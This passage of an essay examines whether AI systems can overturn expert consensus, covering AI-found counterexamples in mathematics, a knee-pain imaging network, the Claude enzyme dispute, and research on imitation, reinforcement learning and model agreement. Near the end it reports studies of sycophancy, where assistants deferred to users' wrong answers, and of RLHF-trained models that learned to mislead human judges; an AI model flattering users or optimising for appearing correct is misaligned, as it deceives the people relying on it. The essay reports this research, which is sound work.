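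Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the questions were so specific, or their answers so contrary to expert belief, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suspected that the model had posed some of the problems itself. According to Infobae, OpenAI did not respond on this point. If the mathematicians are right, it will be hard to document earlier opinion on those questions, because the questions may never have been written down before.

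The volume of material makes these claims harder to check. Bloom had already complained about 100- to 200-page papers that people post after asking an AI system to write and verify a proof. He says no human has read them or will read them. The Association for Human Mathematics asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI, while Michael Douglas of Harvard said the release had begun a new era for mathematics.

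### Whether the problems were easy

Over lunch at Imperial College London, one of Buzzard's colleagues argued that the counterexample to Grothendieck's question had been so easy to find that people could not have spent enough time on the problem. He implied that the question was therefore not very interesting. Buzzard had once worked hard on it for a week, but did not tell him.

The colleague's inference is circular if the AI system's success is the only evidence that a problem was easy. More independent evidence includes the length of the argument, how hard experts had already tried to find one, and how quickly people can find it afterwards. On these measures, the objection fits many of the early results. *Accelerating mathematics*, a post from the Xena Project, observes that the problems AI had solved were usually not that hard, with solutions of a page or two that used no advanced machinery.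 DeepMind's low success rates also suggest that its systems were solving the more accessible problems.

The objection is harder to sustain for the Jacobian conjecture. Arno van den Essen had published a book on the conjecture in 2000. After Alpöge's announcement, van den Essen (2026) showed a simple way to find a counterexample in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. According to Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, others had an infinite family of counterexamples within a day and a geometric explanation within four days. So the counterexample was easy to understand once people had it, but a specialist who had known the problem for decades hadn't found it. Part of the difficulty was not knowing that a counterexample existed.

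Mathematicians also put most of their effort into proving conjectures true, according to Quanta Magazine (2024), which describes how three mathematicians disproved a conjecture from the 1980s after many failed attempts. A famous problem can therefore receive decades of attention but only a brief search for counterexamples, as Bloom suspects happened with unit distances. The colleague may have been partly right, because people can study a question closely and still neglect one possible answer.

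One of Astra's ten results was a proof that non-sofic groups exist, which had been a central open question in group theory. Thezvi reports that Sol and Fable have since proved it too, in their ordinary chat interfaces. This suggests that older models could have found the proof before OpenAI announced it if someone had asked, although the people who tried them already knew that the problem had an answer.

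The objection fails for Navier–Stokes. Experts had worked on the problem for decades, and Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimates that the computing cost several million dollars. Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. He meant that people had come up with the idea that made the last step possible, not that the step was easy.

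## Medicine and biology, where a finding needs an experiment

Anyone can check the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture by hand, and a computer can check a formal proof. In medicine and biology, researchers have to test a machine's finding on new patients or in a laboratory. Even a correct prediction may rest on something unrelated to the body, such as the make of the X-ray machine. The clearest example of a network contradicting medical opinion concerns knee pain, and researchers are still unsure what the network detected.

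### Two explanations for a gap in pain

Knee osteoarthritis is a joint disease that becomes more common with age. In the United States, Black patients report considerably more pain from it than white patients do. One explanation is that their knees are in worse condition. The other is that something outside the knee, such as stress or isolation, makes the same damage hurt more. The first explanation calls for treating the knee with surgery or physical therapy, and the second calls for psychosocial support.

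Researchers had tried to separate the explanations by comparing patients whose X-rays showed equally severe disease. Radiologists measure severity with the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, a score from 0 to 4 based on visible features such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The gap in pain hardly shrank in these comparisons, which seemed to favour causes outside the knee.

That inference depends on the grade capturing whatever in the knee causes pain. This was open to doubt because Kellgren and Lawrence had developed the grade decades earlier in white British populations, and because doctors often saw patients with a low grade and severe pain, or a high grade and little pain.

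A network trained on radiologists' grades could not have tested the assumption, because, as *Machine learning for healthcare that matters* explains, a system trained on clinicians' judgements can perform no better than the clinicians. The knee network mentioned earlier, which Emma Pierson and colleagues described in Nature Medicine in 2021, learned mainly from patients' own reports of pain. Its X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a long-running American study of people with osteoarthritis or at high risk of it.

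Patients in the study rated each knee on a scale from 0 to 100, where a lower score means more pain. Black patients scored 10.6 points lower on average. To find out how much of this gap a measure of severity explains, Pierson's team fitted the equation

pain score = a + b × group + c × severity

where "group" is 1 for Black patients and 0 for everyone else. The number b is the gap that remains between patients with equally severe disease. Its size was 9.7 points when the team used the radiologists' grade as the measure of severity, and 6.1 points when they used the network's prediction. The grade therefore explained 9 per cent of the gap and the network 43 per cent. The team made the same comparison for income and education.

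| Groups compared | Gap in pain score | Explained by the grade | Explained by the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9% | 43% |
| Lower and higher income | 4.2 | 16% | 32% |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 8% | 30% |

All these figures come from patients whose X-rays the team kept out of training. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for the share of the racial gap explained are 3 to 16 per cent for the grade and 33 to 56 per cent for the network, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

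### What the network showed about the knee

The main argument for causes outside the knee relied on severity explaining very little of the gap. The result removes that argument, because a different measure of severity, taken from the same X-rays, explained much more.

The network's predictions differed from the radiologists' grade in more than precision. When the team sorted the predictions into five bands of the same sizes as the five grades, the bands agreed with the grades only 49 per cent of the time and explained far more of the racial gap than the grades did. The grade and 18 other features that radiologists record accounted for 73 per cent of the variation in the predictions, but adjusting for them barely changed the link between prediction and pain. Among patients who started with the same pain, those for whom the network had predicted more pain were also more likely to be in severe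 pain at later visits.

A speaker whose slides the National Academies published went further, arguing that if a knee image predicts pain, the pain is in the knee and not in the head. But 57 per cent of the racial gap in pain remained unexplained, and an image can contain signs that go along with pain without causing it. Body weight is an obvious candidate, because it probably shows on an X-ray and heavier people have more knee pain. Pierson's team checked and found that the network predicted pain better than the grade did within every weight category.

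Race itself is harder to rule out as an explanation. If the network could recognise Black patients from their X-rays, it could lower their predicted scores because Black patients in the training data had reported more pain. The gap in the equation would then shrink even if the network had detected nothing wrong in their knees. The team showed that the predictions still tracked pain among patients of the same race, so they did not depend on race alone. But that result doesn't establish how much of the 43 per cent depended on race.

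In a more informative experiment, Pierson and colleagues retrained the network without any Black patients, so it had no direct way to learn that Black patients report more pain. It still explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap in pain as the standard grade did. Networks trained on equally large but diverse groups explained 4.9 times as much on average. Pierson and colleagues took the difference as evidence that a network needs diverse patients to learn which features matter. Some of the difference could also come from the networks recognising race, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Even the lower figure supports their main claim that the standard grade misses something relevant to Black patients' pain.

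The network predicted any one person's pain poorly, explaining 16 per cent of the variation between knees, compared with 10 per cent for the grade. Pierson and colleagues could not say which features it used, and they called for tests in independent populations.

### Pain, beans and beer

Hill, Byrum and colleagues (2023), in *An Algorithmic Approach to Understanding Osteoarthritic Knee Pain*, trained a similar network and got a similar result. Their network explained 14 per cent of the variation in pain. But they also used patients from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, so their study was not the independent test that Pierson's team had asked for.

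The network identified 56 per cent of the painful knees that radiologists had graded 0. At a similar cut-off across all grades, however, it also flagged as painful 39 per cent of the knees that hurt little or not at all. For severe pain, it was right 95.5 per cent of the time but detected only 4 of 472 severely painful knees. Severe pain was so rare that answering "no" every time would have been slightly more accurate.

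Hill and colleagues argued that the amount of pain a network can predict from an image sets a minimum for how much pain comes from the structure of the knee. Two of them, Brandon Hill and Peter Schilling, later helped show why this doesn't follow. In the study described in Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer—they don't*, they trained networks on X-rays from the same collection to predict whether people avoided refried beans or beer. The networks were surprisingly accurate, although nothing in a knee shows what a person eats or drinks.

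The explanation is shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a clue that happens to correlate with the answer. Clinics used different X-ray equipment and markers, and these differences can correlate with who the patients were. When the researchers removed one clue, the network learned to use another. They could even train a network to predict the year an X-ray was taken. Hill concluded that the burden of proof "just goes way up" when researchers use such models to discover new patterns in medicine.

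Pierson's team had already checked for part of this problem by training the network on patients from four of the study's five sites and testing it on the fifth, repeating this for each site. On average, the network explained 31 per cent of the racial gap at the excluded site, compared with 7 per cent for the grade, so markers peculiar to one site can't account for the result. Since all five sites belonged to the same study, the test is less demanding than one on patients from an unrelated hospital. The pain finding has much better support than the beans and beer predictions, but nobody in these studies established what the network was responding to.

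### Sex in the eye and race in the chest

The knee network improved on a measure that radiologists already used. Other networks have extracted information that specialists didn't know an image contained. In a 2018 study by Ryan Poplin and colleagues, the networks mentioned earlier that read photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, also predicted patients' sex and age. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021) calls such associations previously unknown, which is a weaker claim than saying specialists had believed them impossible.

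For race, there is better evidence of a prior belief. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, by Judy Gichoya and colleagues, describes a widely held but tacit belief among radiologists that it is almost impossible to identify a patient's race from a medical image. A textbook from before the study would be stronger evidence, since this description comes from the paper that contradicted the belief. But several of the researchers work in radiology, and a tacit belief is unlikely to appear in a textbook.

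The team measured performance by the area under the curve, or AUC, which here is the chance that a network gives a random Black patient a higher score for being Black than it gives a random patient who isn't Black. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The networks scored 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms when the team tested them on data from a different source than the training set. The team used patients' self-reported race as the correct answer and treated race as a social category, not a biological one.

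The team then looked for a simple explanation:

- Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55.
- Patients' diagnoses gave between 0.52 and 0.61, and the networks did just as well on patients with no recorded disease.
- Breast density gave 0.54, or 0.61 together with age.
- Age, sex, disease and body type combined gave about 0.65.
- With the information about bone density removed from chest X-rays, the networks still scored about 0.95 for Black patients.

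They also damaged the images to find out where the signal was. In most cases the networks performed almost as well with one ninth of a chest X-ray as with the whole. They still recognised race after one filter had removed so much of the image that people could no longer make out any anatomy. They beat chance even on images reduced to 4 by 4 pixels, but heavy blurring lowered the AUC to between 0.64 and 0.72. The signal seems to be spread across the whole image. The team could not identify it, but said a combination of small differences might be partly responsible.

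Researchers got a different result when they tried this with ultrasound videos of the heart. According to *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, their networks predicted age and sex accurately at other hospitals, but their predictions of race were worse and didn't carry over well. Their experiments suggested that the networks predicted race indirectly, by predicting other characteristics that differ between racial groups in a large set of patients. This explanation may not apply to X-rays, where performance did carry over between hospitals, but it is a plausible account of how a network could recognise race without any single visible sign.

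Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) reported in *Bias in vital signs?* that models can learn patients' race or ethnicity from their vital signs alone. If routine measurements contain this information, it is less surprising that X-rays do too.

The networks' results refuted radiologists' belief that X-rays don't reveal a patient's race, but radiologists still can't see it themselves. Gichoya and colleagues thought this was dangerous, because a diagnostic network could use race to reach worse conclusions about some patients and the radiologist checking it would not notice.

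### The enzyme dispute

Anthropic asked Claude to search public DNA databases for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, the reverse of the usual direction in a cell. In September 2026 the company reported that Claude had found a new enzyme system with only high-level direction from its scientists (*Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, 2026).

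*Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) reports that about 950 copies of Claude examined more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases in 21 hours and narrowed some 3,500 candidate systems to 20. One copy flagged a long row of repeats while reading the DNA next to an odd-looking enzyme. It counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them and searched the literature for an earlier description.

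The enzyme comes from jumbo phages, unusually large viruses that infect bacteria. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues named the family ART in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. Each system has the enzyme, a partner gene and an array of repeated units, each about 200 DNA letters long. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. Biologists first noticed CRISPR as a strange repeat too. In data from infected bacteria, the team found that the array produces separate short RNAs, which is evidence that it has a function, though nobody yet knows what that is. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota called the results interesting but preliminary and said they did not demonstrate gene editing.

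ART may be a real discovery without overturning any belief. None of the accounts names a biologist who had said such a system could not exist. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* notes that a 2021 paper had already described the enzyme in a phage called MarsHill and the non-coding region beside it. Anthropic claims that Claude was the first to notice the repeats in that region and connect them with the partner gene.

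Reverse transcriptases normally build DNA by copying a strand of RNA. IFLScience's *Scientists Thought They Knew How New DNA Was Made* describes a bacterial defence system in which one enzyme does this and a second uses part of itself as the template. A group of amino acids in the second enzyme mimics RNA and determines the sequence of the new DNA. Researchers found this by imaging the molecules with an electron microscope. This discovery contradicts a general belief about where the sequence of new DNA comes from, whereas ART adds to a list that biologists already expected to grow.

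Days after Anthropic's announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. They had not published their findings. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), they had used Claude for three of those years to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared their key findings with it in the process. Mestre said his group had found the RNA array and the associated protein more than a year earlier. He worried that Anthropic had used their work to train later models.

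Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work on the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists had no access to them. The two sides' claims about who was first are compatible, because Mestre's group could have found the system years ago and Anthropic could still be the first to describe it publicly. Dated laboratory records could establish when Mestre's group found it.

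Such records would not show whether Claude reached the result independently. Yoon and colleagues offer some evidence that it did, because the transcripts show the agent finding the repeats by reading the DNA directly. The researchers also traced this behaviour to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. But a model could have learned from earlier text that such systems are worth looking for and still have needed to find the repeats in the data. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* says there is no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work. An outside audit of the training data would be a better test than either side's statement. The same problem arose with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, where mathematicians had also used the company's models for related work.

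### Why doctors and biologists take longer to accept a result

Networks find correlations, which can be useful for prediction even when they suggest the wrong cause. *SHORTKIT-ML* lists several cases from medical imaging. Some networks appeared to detect collapsed lungs but relied on the chest drains that doctors insert to treat them. Such a network would tend to miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most. In another case, the identity of the scanner predicted hip fractures perfectly. *RoentMod*, a study of chest X-ray models, attributes the slow adoption of these systems partly to their poor performance on unfamiliar data and to the difficulty of explaining their decisions.

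Researchers often try to rule out shortcuts with heat maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affected a prediction. Pierson's team used one to show that their network was responding to the knee joint and not to the edge of the picture. *Mask of Truth*, which covered up parts of chest X-rays and eye photographs, found that this kind of evidence has limits, because a network can respond to the right region and still use the wrong feature in it. Masking gave clear signs of shortcuts in the chest X-rays, but a similar comparison of performance on eye photographs revealed none.

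Laboratory tests can rule out many of these errors, but they take time and materials, and most candidates fail. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that Claude designed proteins to attach to 15 targets and succeeded with 14. Of the individual designs, 22 to 35 per cent worked, which is above the 10 to 15 per cent the company gives as typical for the field, but researchers also had to make and test the designs that failed. Yoon and colleagues cite several earlier AI systems whose hypotheses about biological mechanisms succeeded in the laboratory. Those successes show that AI can propose correct explanations, but they count as overturned beliefs only where biologists had expected a different answer.

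In medicine the final test is whether patients do better. Doctors in the United States are more likely to replace a knee with a high Kellgren–Lawrence grade. Pierson and colleagues estimated that if doctors used the network's measure instead of the grade, the share of Black patients' knees potentially eligible for surgery would double from 11 to 22 per cent. They called this analysis speculative because they had not observed how doctors decide on surgery. They also could not assess how using the network's measure would affect patients. To find out, researchers would have to take people with severe pain, a low grade and a high score from the network, assign them at random to surgery or another treatment, and compare their pain over the following years. Such a trial carries more risk than trying an engine's opening in a game of Go, because a knee replacement can't be reversed.

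## Can language models go beyond the consensus in their training text?

A language model produced OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture. Such a model first learns by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of pages that people wrote. If nine in ten texts that mention a conjecture treat it as true, the best prediction is a 90 per cent chance that the next one will too. More data and a larger network make the prediction more accurate, which should bring the model closer to what people already believe. By this argument, a language model is unlikely to produce a disproof.

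### Why imitation looks like a ceiling

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves a simple version of this objection. Suppose several experts write the training data, each is equally likely to answer any given question, and a model learns to imitate the mixture perfectly. The model's average score is then the average of the experts' scores, so it can't exceed the best expert's score, even with unlimited data.

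Early language models repeated popular errors. *TruthfulQA*, by Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans (2021), tested models on 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The best model answered 58 per cent truthfully, compared with 94 per cent for people, and larger models generally did worse than smaller ones. The researchers chose many of the questions because GPT-3 had answered them wrongly in an early version of the test, so the result exaggerates how often models repeat misconceptions. But the effect of size is what we would expect if models imitate their training text, since a larger model is better at predicting the false statements in it as well as the true ones.

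The objection depends on four assumptions, none of which has to be true: that a model gives each answer as often as the writers of its training text do, that those writers all write about every subject, that they understood everything in their text, and that training ends with imitation.

### Averaging out mistakes

Five independent judges who are each right 60 per cent of the time give a correct majority verdict 68 per cent of the time. With 101 such judges, the figure is about 98 per cent. If all the judges make the same mistakes, the majority is right 60 per cent of the time, however many there are. If five independent judges are each right only 40 per cent of the time, their majority is right 32 per cent of the time. A vote therefore does worse than a randomly chosen person on a question most people get wrong.

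A language model can produce the same result as this kind of vote without anybody counting answers. It gives each possible continuation a probability p, and a program normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. A temperature setting, T, like the one in AlphaGo, replaces each p with p^(1/T) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model gives a good chess move a probability of 0.4 and two blunders 0.3 each. Lowering the temperature favours the good move, which is the most probable because the players who blundered were split between two moves. At a temperature of 1 the model plays the good move 40 per cent of the time, at 0.1 about 90 per cent, and at 0.001 practically always.

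Zhang and colleagues tested this with ChessFormer, small language models that learned chess from records of games on the website Lichess. The models predicted each record one character at a time and never saw a board, the rules or the players' ratings. One model trained only on games between players rated up to 1,000, another up to 1,300 and a third up to 1,500. The team estimated each model's rating from 300 games against the engine Stockfish at three levels of difficulty.

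At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models reached a rating of around 1,500. That is a large gap for the model trained on players rated up to 1,000, since a player 450 Elo points stronger than an opponent should score about 93 per cent. The third model did no better than the best players in its training set.

The team also analysed 100 games that the first model played against Stockfish's lowest level, to see what the temperature had changed.

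| Temperature | Average chance of winning, by Stockfish's estimate | Moves that matched Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 37.8% | 22.6% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% |

The average gain of about two percentage points came mostly from a small number of positions, where the gain could exceed five points. This fits the idea that a weak player often plays reasonably until they make one serious blunder, and that different players blunder in different places.

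Zhang and colleagues think the third model failed because the players it learned from were too alike. A player rated 1,000 may play like a 1,500 player who makes random mistakes, but the same isn't true of 1,500 and 2,000 players. In common positions, the moves in the 1,500 set did vary less than those in the other two, but with only three training sets, this is weak evidence. It's also possible that a network of that size, playing without a board, can't get much beyond 1,500, in which case all three models would end up near the same rating. Training a larger network on the same games could show which explanation is right.

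Whatever the reason, ChessFormer did not correct anyone's beliefs about chess. It chose moves that its teachers had also played, but more consistently, and stronger players already knew better moves. Zhang and colleagues say the effect is not evidence that a model can produce solutions beyond a human expert.

Averaging can produce the right answer even when most people get it wrong, provided they make different mistakes. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented a world of fictional people, places and companies, and simulated experts who each knew some of the facts and held false beliefs about the rest. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, on what the experts wrote. With 100 experts who each knew a random 20 per cent of the facts, the model answered over 80 per cent of questions correctly at low temperature. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed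 close to the experts' own. Only about 20 per cent of the experts knew any given fact, but the others' errors were spread over many different answers. Averaging does not correct a false consensus in this way, because most people share the same error.

### Combining what different people know

A model can also answer questions in each subject as its specialists would, as Cunningham pointed out. Abreu and colleagues call this skill selection. For two experts, a and b, they show that a model can beat both only if

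average of (score of a − score of b) × (share of text by a − share of text by b) > 0

where the average runs over the test questions. In words, the expert who is better on a question must also tend to be the one who writes about it. In their simulated world, experts who each knew only 1 per cent of the facts could together train a model to near-perfect accuracy, as long as there were enough of them and they mostly kept to what they knew.

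Skill selection can't correct the specialists. Abreu and colleagues describe a process that is more useful for that purpose, skill generalisation, in which the model answers a question that none of its teachers could. For example, one expert might know who employs a certain person and another which city that employer is in, but neither can say which city the person works in. The team trained a billion-parameter model on the separate facts, along with 80,000 examples of two-step questions that a single expert could answer. The model then answered 34 per cent of the questions that needed two experts, against 20 per cent for a method that guesses from how often words appear together. Varying the wording of the separate facts raised this to 37 per cent. When the model could write down the intermediate step first, it answered over 60 per cent.

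Connecting findings that are already in the training text is a modest achievement, but it can matter. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one group of medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, while another reported unusually viscous blood in people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers lose circulation in the cold. Few people had read both. Swanson proposed fish oil as a treatment, and a small controlled trial published three years later found that it helped some patients. He made the connection himself, using a library database, but his method needed only published text.

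The disproof of the unit distance conjecture also connected a geometry question to number theory that few geometers knew. Abreu and colleagues' experiments are much simpler. Their questions had exactly two steps and a fixed form, and the training data showed the model how to combine the steps, whereas nobody had shown the model which two facts to connect in the unit distance problem. They also say that their framework doesn't cover skill discovery, meaning abilities that none of the experts had even in part.

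### Patterns that the writers did not see

Text records measurements, case histories and the moves of games as well as its authors' opinions. A model that predicts such records well has to learn something about whatever produced them. ChessFormer was not given the rules of chess, but it learned enough of them to play whole games. People already knew those rules, but the same process can pick up a regularity that nobody has noticed.

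Materials science provides an early test. *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature* (Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues, 2019) trained a simple word-prediction model on 3.3 million abstracts. The model represents each word as a list of numbers, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. The study looked for materials that no abstract had described as thermoelectric, meaning able to turn heat into electricity, but whose lists resembled the one for the word "thermoelectric". To check the method, the study repeated it with abstracts published before various dates. On average, the model's 50 best candidates were eight times as likely as a random unstudied material to be studied as thermoelectrics within the next five years.

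That shows the model could predict which materials researchers would study next, which is not quite the same as predicting which materials would work, because researchers might have chosen them for bad reasons.

Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models could predict research results, in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*. They took abstracts of recent neuroscience papers and wrote a second version of each with the main result changed, for example reversed. Language models picked the real version 81 per cent of the time, and neuroscientists 63 per cent. The team looked for signs that the models had memorised the abstracts and found none. The experts' guesses are a rough record of what people in the field expected, so the models improved on expert opinion wherever they chose correctly and most experts did not. But the models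 only had to recognise a result that somebody had already obtained and reported, which is easier than proposing one.

A written theory can also imply something that its author rejects. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) uses Einstein as an example. In 1917 he found that his equations of general relativity did not allow an unchanging universe full of matter, so he added a term to allow one. In 1929 Edwin Hubble showed that distant galaxies are moving away, as the original equations had implied. A reader in 1920 who worked through the original equations and trusted them would have contradicted Einstein and most astronomers, using only what they had written.

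That reader would still have needed a reason to trust the equations over the experts. Text alone may not provide one, so a way of checking the answer becomes important.

### Does reinforcement learning add anything?

AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman strength from rewards alone, but it could play millions of complete games under known rules. A language model trained with checkable rewards first learns to imitate its training text, and researchers disagree about how much the rewards then improve it.

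The dispute turns on a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

so a model with a 1 per cent chance per attempt has a 92 per cent chance of at least one success in 256. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual puzzles. With one attempt, the trained models did better. With a large number of attempts, the original models caught up and then solved more problems than the trained ones.

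An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose the original model has a 1 per cent chance of solving each of two problems. Training raises the chance to 50 per cent on the first and reduces it to zero on the second. With one attempt per problem, the average success rate rises from 1 to 25 per cent. With 256 attempts per problem, the average chance of at least one success falls from 92 to 50 per cent. Yue and colleagues concluded that training makes the model more likely to use solutions it could already produce, but narrows the range of problems it can solve at all. In support of this, they found that the original model already gave high probability to the trained model's solutions. By contrast, they found that a model could gain new methods by imitating a stronger model.

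Later work challenged the measure, the length of the training and the choice of tasks. A model that makes hundreds of attempts at a problem with a short numerical answer will sometimes get the number right through faulty reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as correct only if both the answer and the reasoning were right. By this measure, the trained model kept its lead on competition mathematics even with many attempts. They used another AI model to judge the reasoning, so the result depends on that model's accuracy.

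In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for much longer than usual and on more varied problems. The trained model solved some logic puzzles that the original model failed to solve however many attempts it had. The largest gains came where the original model was weakest. In mathematics, where it was already strong, longer training sometimes reduced its success over many attempts, as Yue and colleagues had found.

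The cleanest evidence that models can gain new abilities comes from artificial tasks. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model made-up operations on strings of letters, then trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correctly applying two of them in a row. It got better at applying three or more in a row, which it had never practised, so it had learned to combine operations it already knew. Training the model to imitate correct solutions to the same two-step problems did not have this effect.

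These results are compatible. Training can make a model more reliable on problems it already solves occasionally, and it can teach the model new combinations on problems it initially can't solve. All four studies used models far smaller than the ones that have disproved conjectures, and they don't show how the balance between these two effects changes with much more training.

For overturning beliefs, the difference between adding new abilities to a model and sharpening existing ones matters less than it seems. A model that finds a particular proof once in a million attempts needs about 700,000 attempts for an even chance of finding it, and then somebody has to recognise the right one. Training that raises the rate to one in ten would count as sharpening, but it would reduce an impractical search to an afternoon's work. AlphaGo's search similarly found moves that its network, trained to imitate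 human players, rated as very unlikely.

To go beyond the consensus, a model needs to be trained with a reward that doesn't come from expert opinion, such as a proof checker's result or patients' reports of their own pain. Many disputed beliefs in history, economics or ethics can't be checked this way, so a model has to rely on its own judgement or that of other models.

### Asking several models

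If no checker exists, one could ask many models the same question and take the most popular answer. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues tested this method in *Consensus is Not Verification* (2026). They asked five publicly available models, with between 4 billion and 235 billion parameters, the same yes-or-no questions. Each model answered every question 25 times, so a vote across all the models had 125 answers per question. The questions came from four sets: 100 on common sense, 100 on facts from a reading test, 100 on events after the models' training data ended, and 35 from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems.

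They tried five ways of combining the answers, including taking a simple majority and giving more weight to confident answers or to answers that the model predicted would be popular. Another was to choose the answer that was more popular than the models had predicted. This method works with people when a minority knows the truth and also knows that most others don't. For instance, many people think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Those who know it is Harrisburg expect others to make this mistake, so "Harrisburg" gets more votes than the crowd as a whole predicts.

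No method was consistently better than asking the model once. On the questions about future events, every method did about as well as guessing. On the factual questions, voting raised one model's accuracy from 74 to 80 per cent but left another's at 80. With only 100 questions, the margin of error is around eight percentage points, so voting may have a benefit too small for this experiment to detect.

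On the expert questions, the models' vote was right on two questions out of 35 (5.7 per cent), whereas tossing a coin would have got half right. The people who built Humanity's Last Exam kept questions that leading models had got wrong, so this figure does not measure how often models are wrong about hard questions in general. But it is good evidence that models' errors are correlated, because these five models should have been right about half the time if their mistakes had been unrelated to those of the models used to select the questions.

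The models showed similar agreement in mathematics. When more than one model got a question wrong in a standard set called MATH, they gave the same wrong answer 53 per cent of the time. Raising the temperature changed the most popular answer in only 2.9 per cent of cases.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested whether the models agree only because they were trained on the same false statements. They gave the models 10,000 strings of random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D, though no answer was right. Some pairs of models agreed more often than chance, with a score of up to 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Shared knowledge can't explain this, so the models must also have tendencies in common. These could be as simple as preferring a letter that appears in the string, and the test doesn't show how much they contribute to shared factual errors.

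Agreement between language models is therefore weak evidence for or against a human consensus. The models were better at predicting what other models would answer than at identifying the right answer. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggest that predicted agreement might be more useful for flagging questions where a system should look something up before answering.

With a checker, one correct answer among thousands of wrong ones is enough, but the checker doesn't help if every attempt contains the same mistake.

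### Deferring to what people say

A model may not try to solve a problem it could solve, because people have told it that the problem is hard. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, who used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Erdős Problem 728, found that GPT-5.2 made little headway when they told it that a problem was open. That makes sense because the model learned from text, where "this is an open problem" usually comes before a summary of partial results and hardly ever before a solution.

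Barreto and Price were trying to solve problems, not running an experiment, so their observation could have other explanations. For example, the problems they described as open may have been harder. A controlled test would give a model the same problems many times, each time choosing at random whether to say that the problem is open, say that it was solved last year, or say nothing about its status. The test would also have to count false claims of success, because telling a model that a problem has a solution might make it more likely to invent one.

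*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five AI assistants for a related habit, deference to the user. The assistants answered factual questions with and without a hint about what the user believed. When the user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27 per cent. When the user asked Claude 1.3 whether it was sure, it wrongly apologised for a mistake on 98 per cent of the questions it had answered correctly. These are old models, and the rates for current ones may be very different.

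The same team looked for a cause in the human ratings that developers train assistants on. When people chose between two answers, one of the best predictors of their choice was whether an answer agreed with the user's stated views. Training on those choices hinders a model from contradicting a consensus more than plain imitation does, because the text it first learned from contains at least some dissent.

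Training on approval can also reward answers for looking right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) trained models on human-style approval, then gave people a few minutes to judge the answers. The models became more convincing but no more accurate. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and by 18 on programming problems. So if a model trained this way persuades people that an old belief is wrong, their agreement is weak evidence that the belief is wrong.

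Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, thinks the usual benchmarks make the problem worse because they test whether a model can give answers that people already have. He would like to measure whether models challenge claims in their training data and ask questions that aren't obvious. He suggests, for example, testing a model on a discovery too recent for it to know about.

### Models that stop at a date

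Researchers can test this with a model trained only on old text, because people now know which beliefs of the time were wrong. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions from before 1931. The paper suggests asking such models for inventions that came soon after their training text ends, such as Alan Turing's theoretical computing machine of 1936 or the photocopying process that Chester Carlson patented in 1942.

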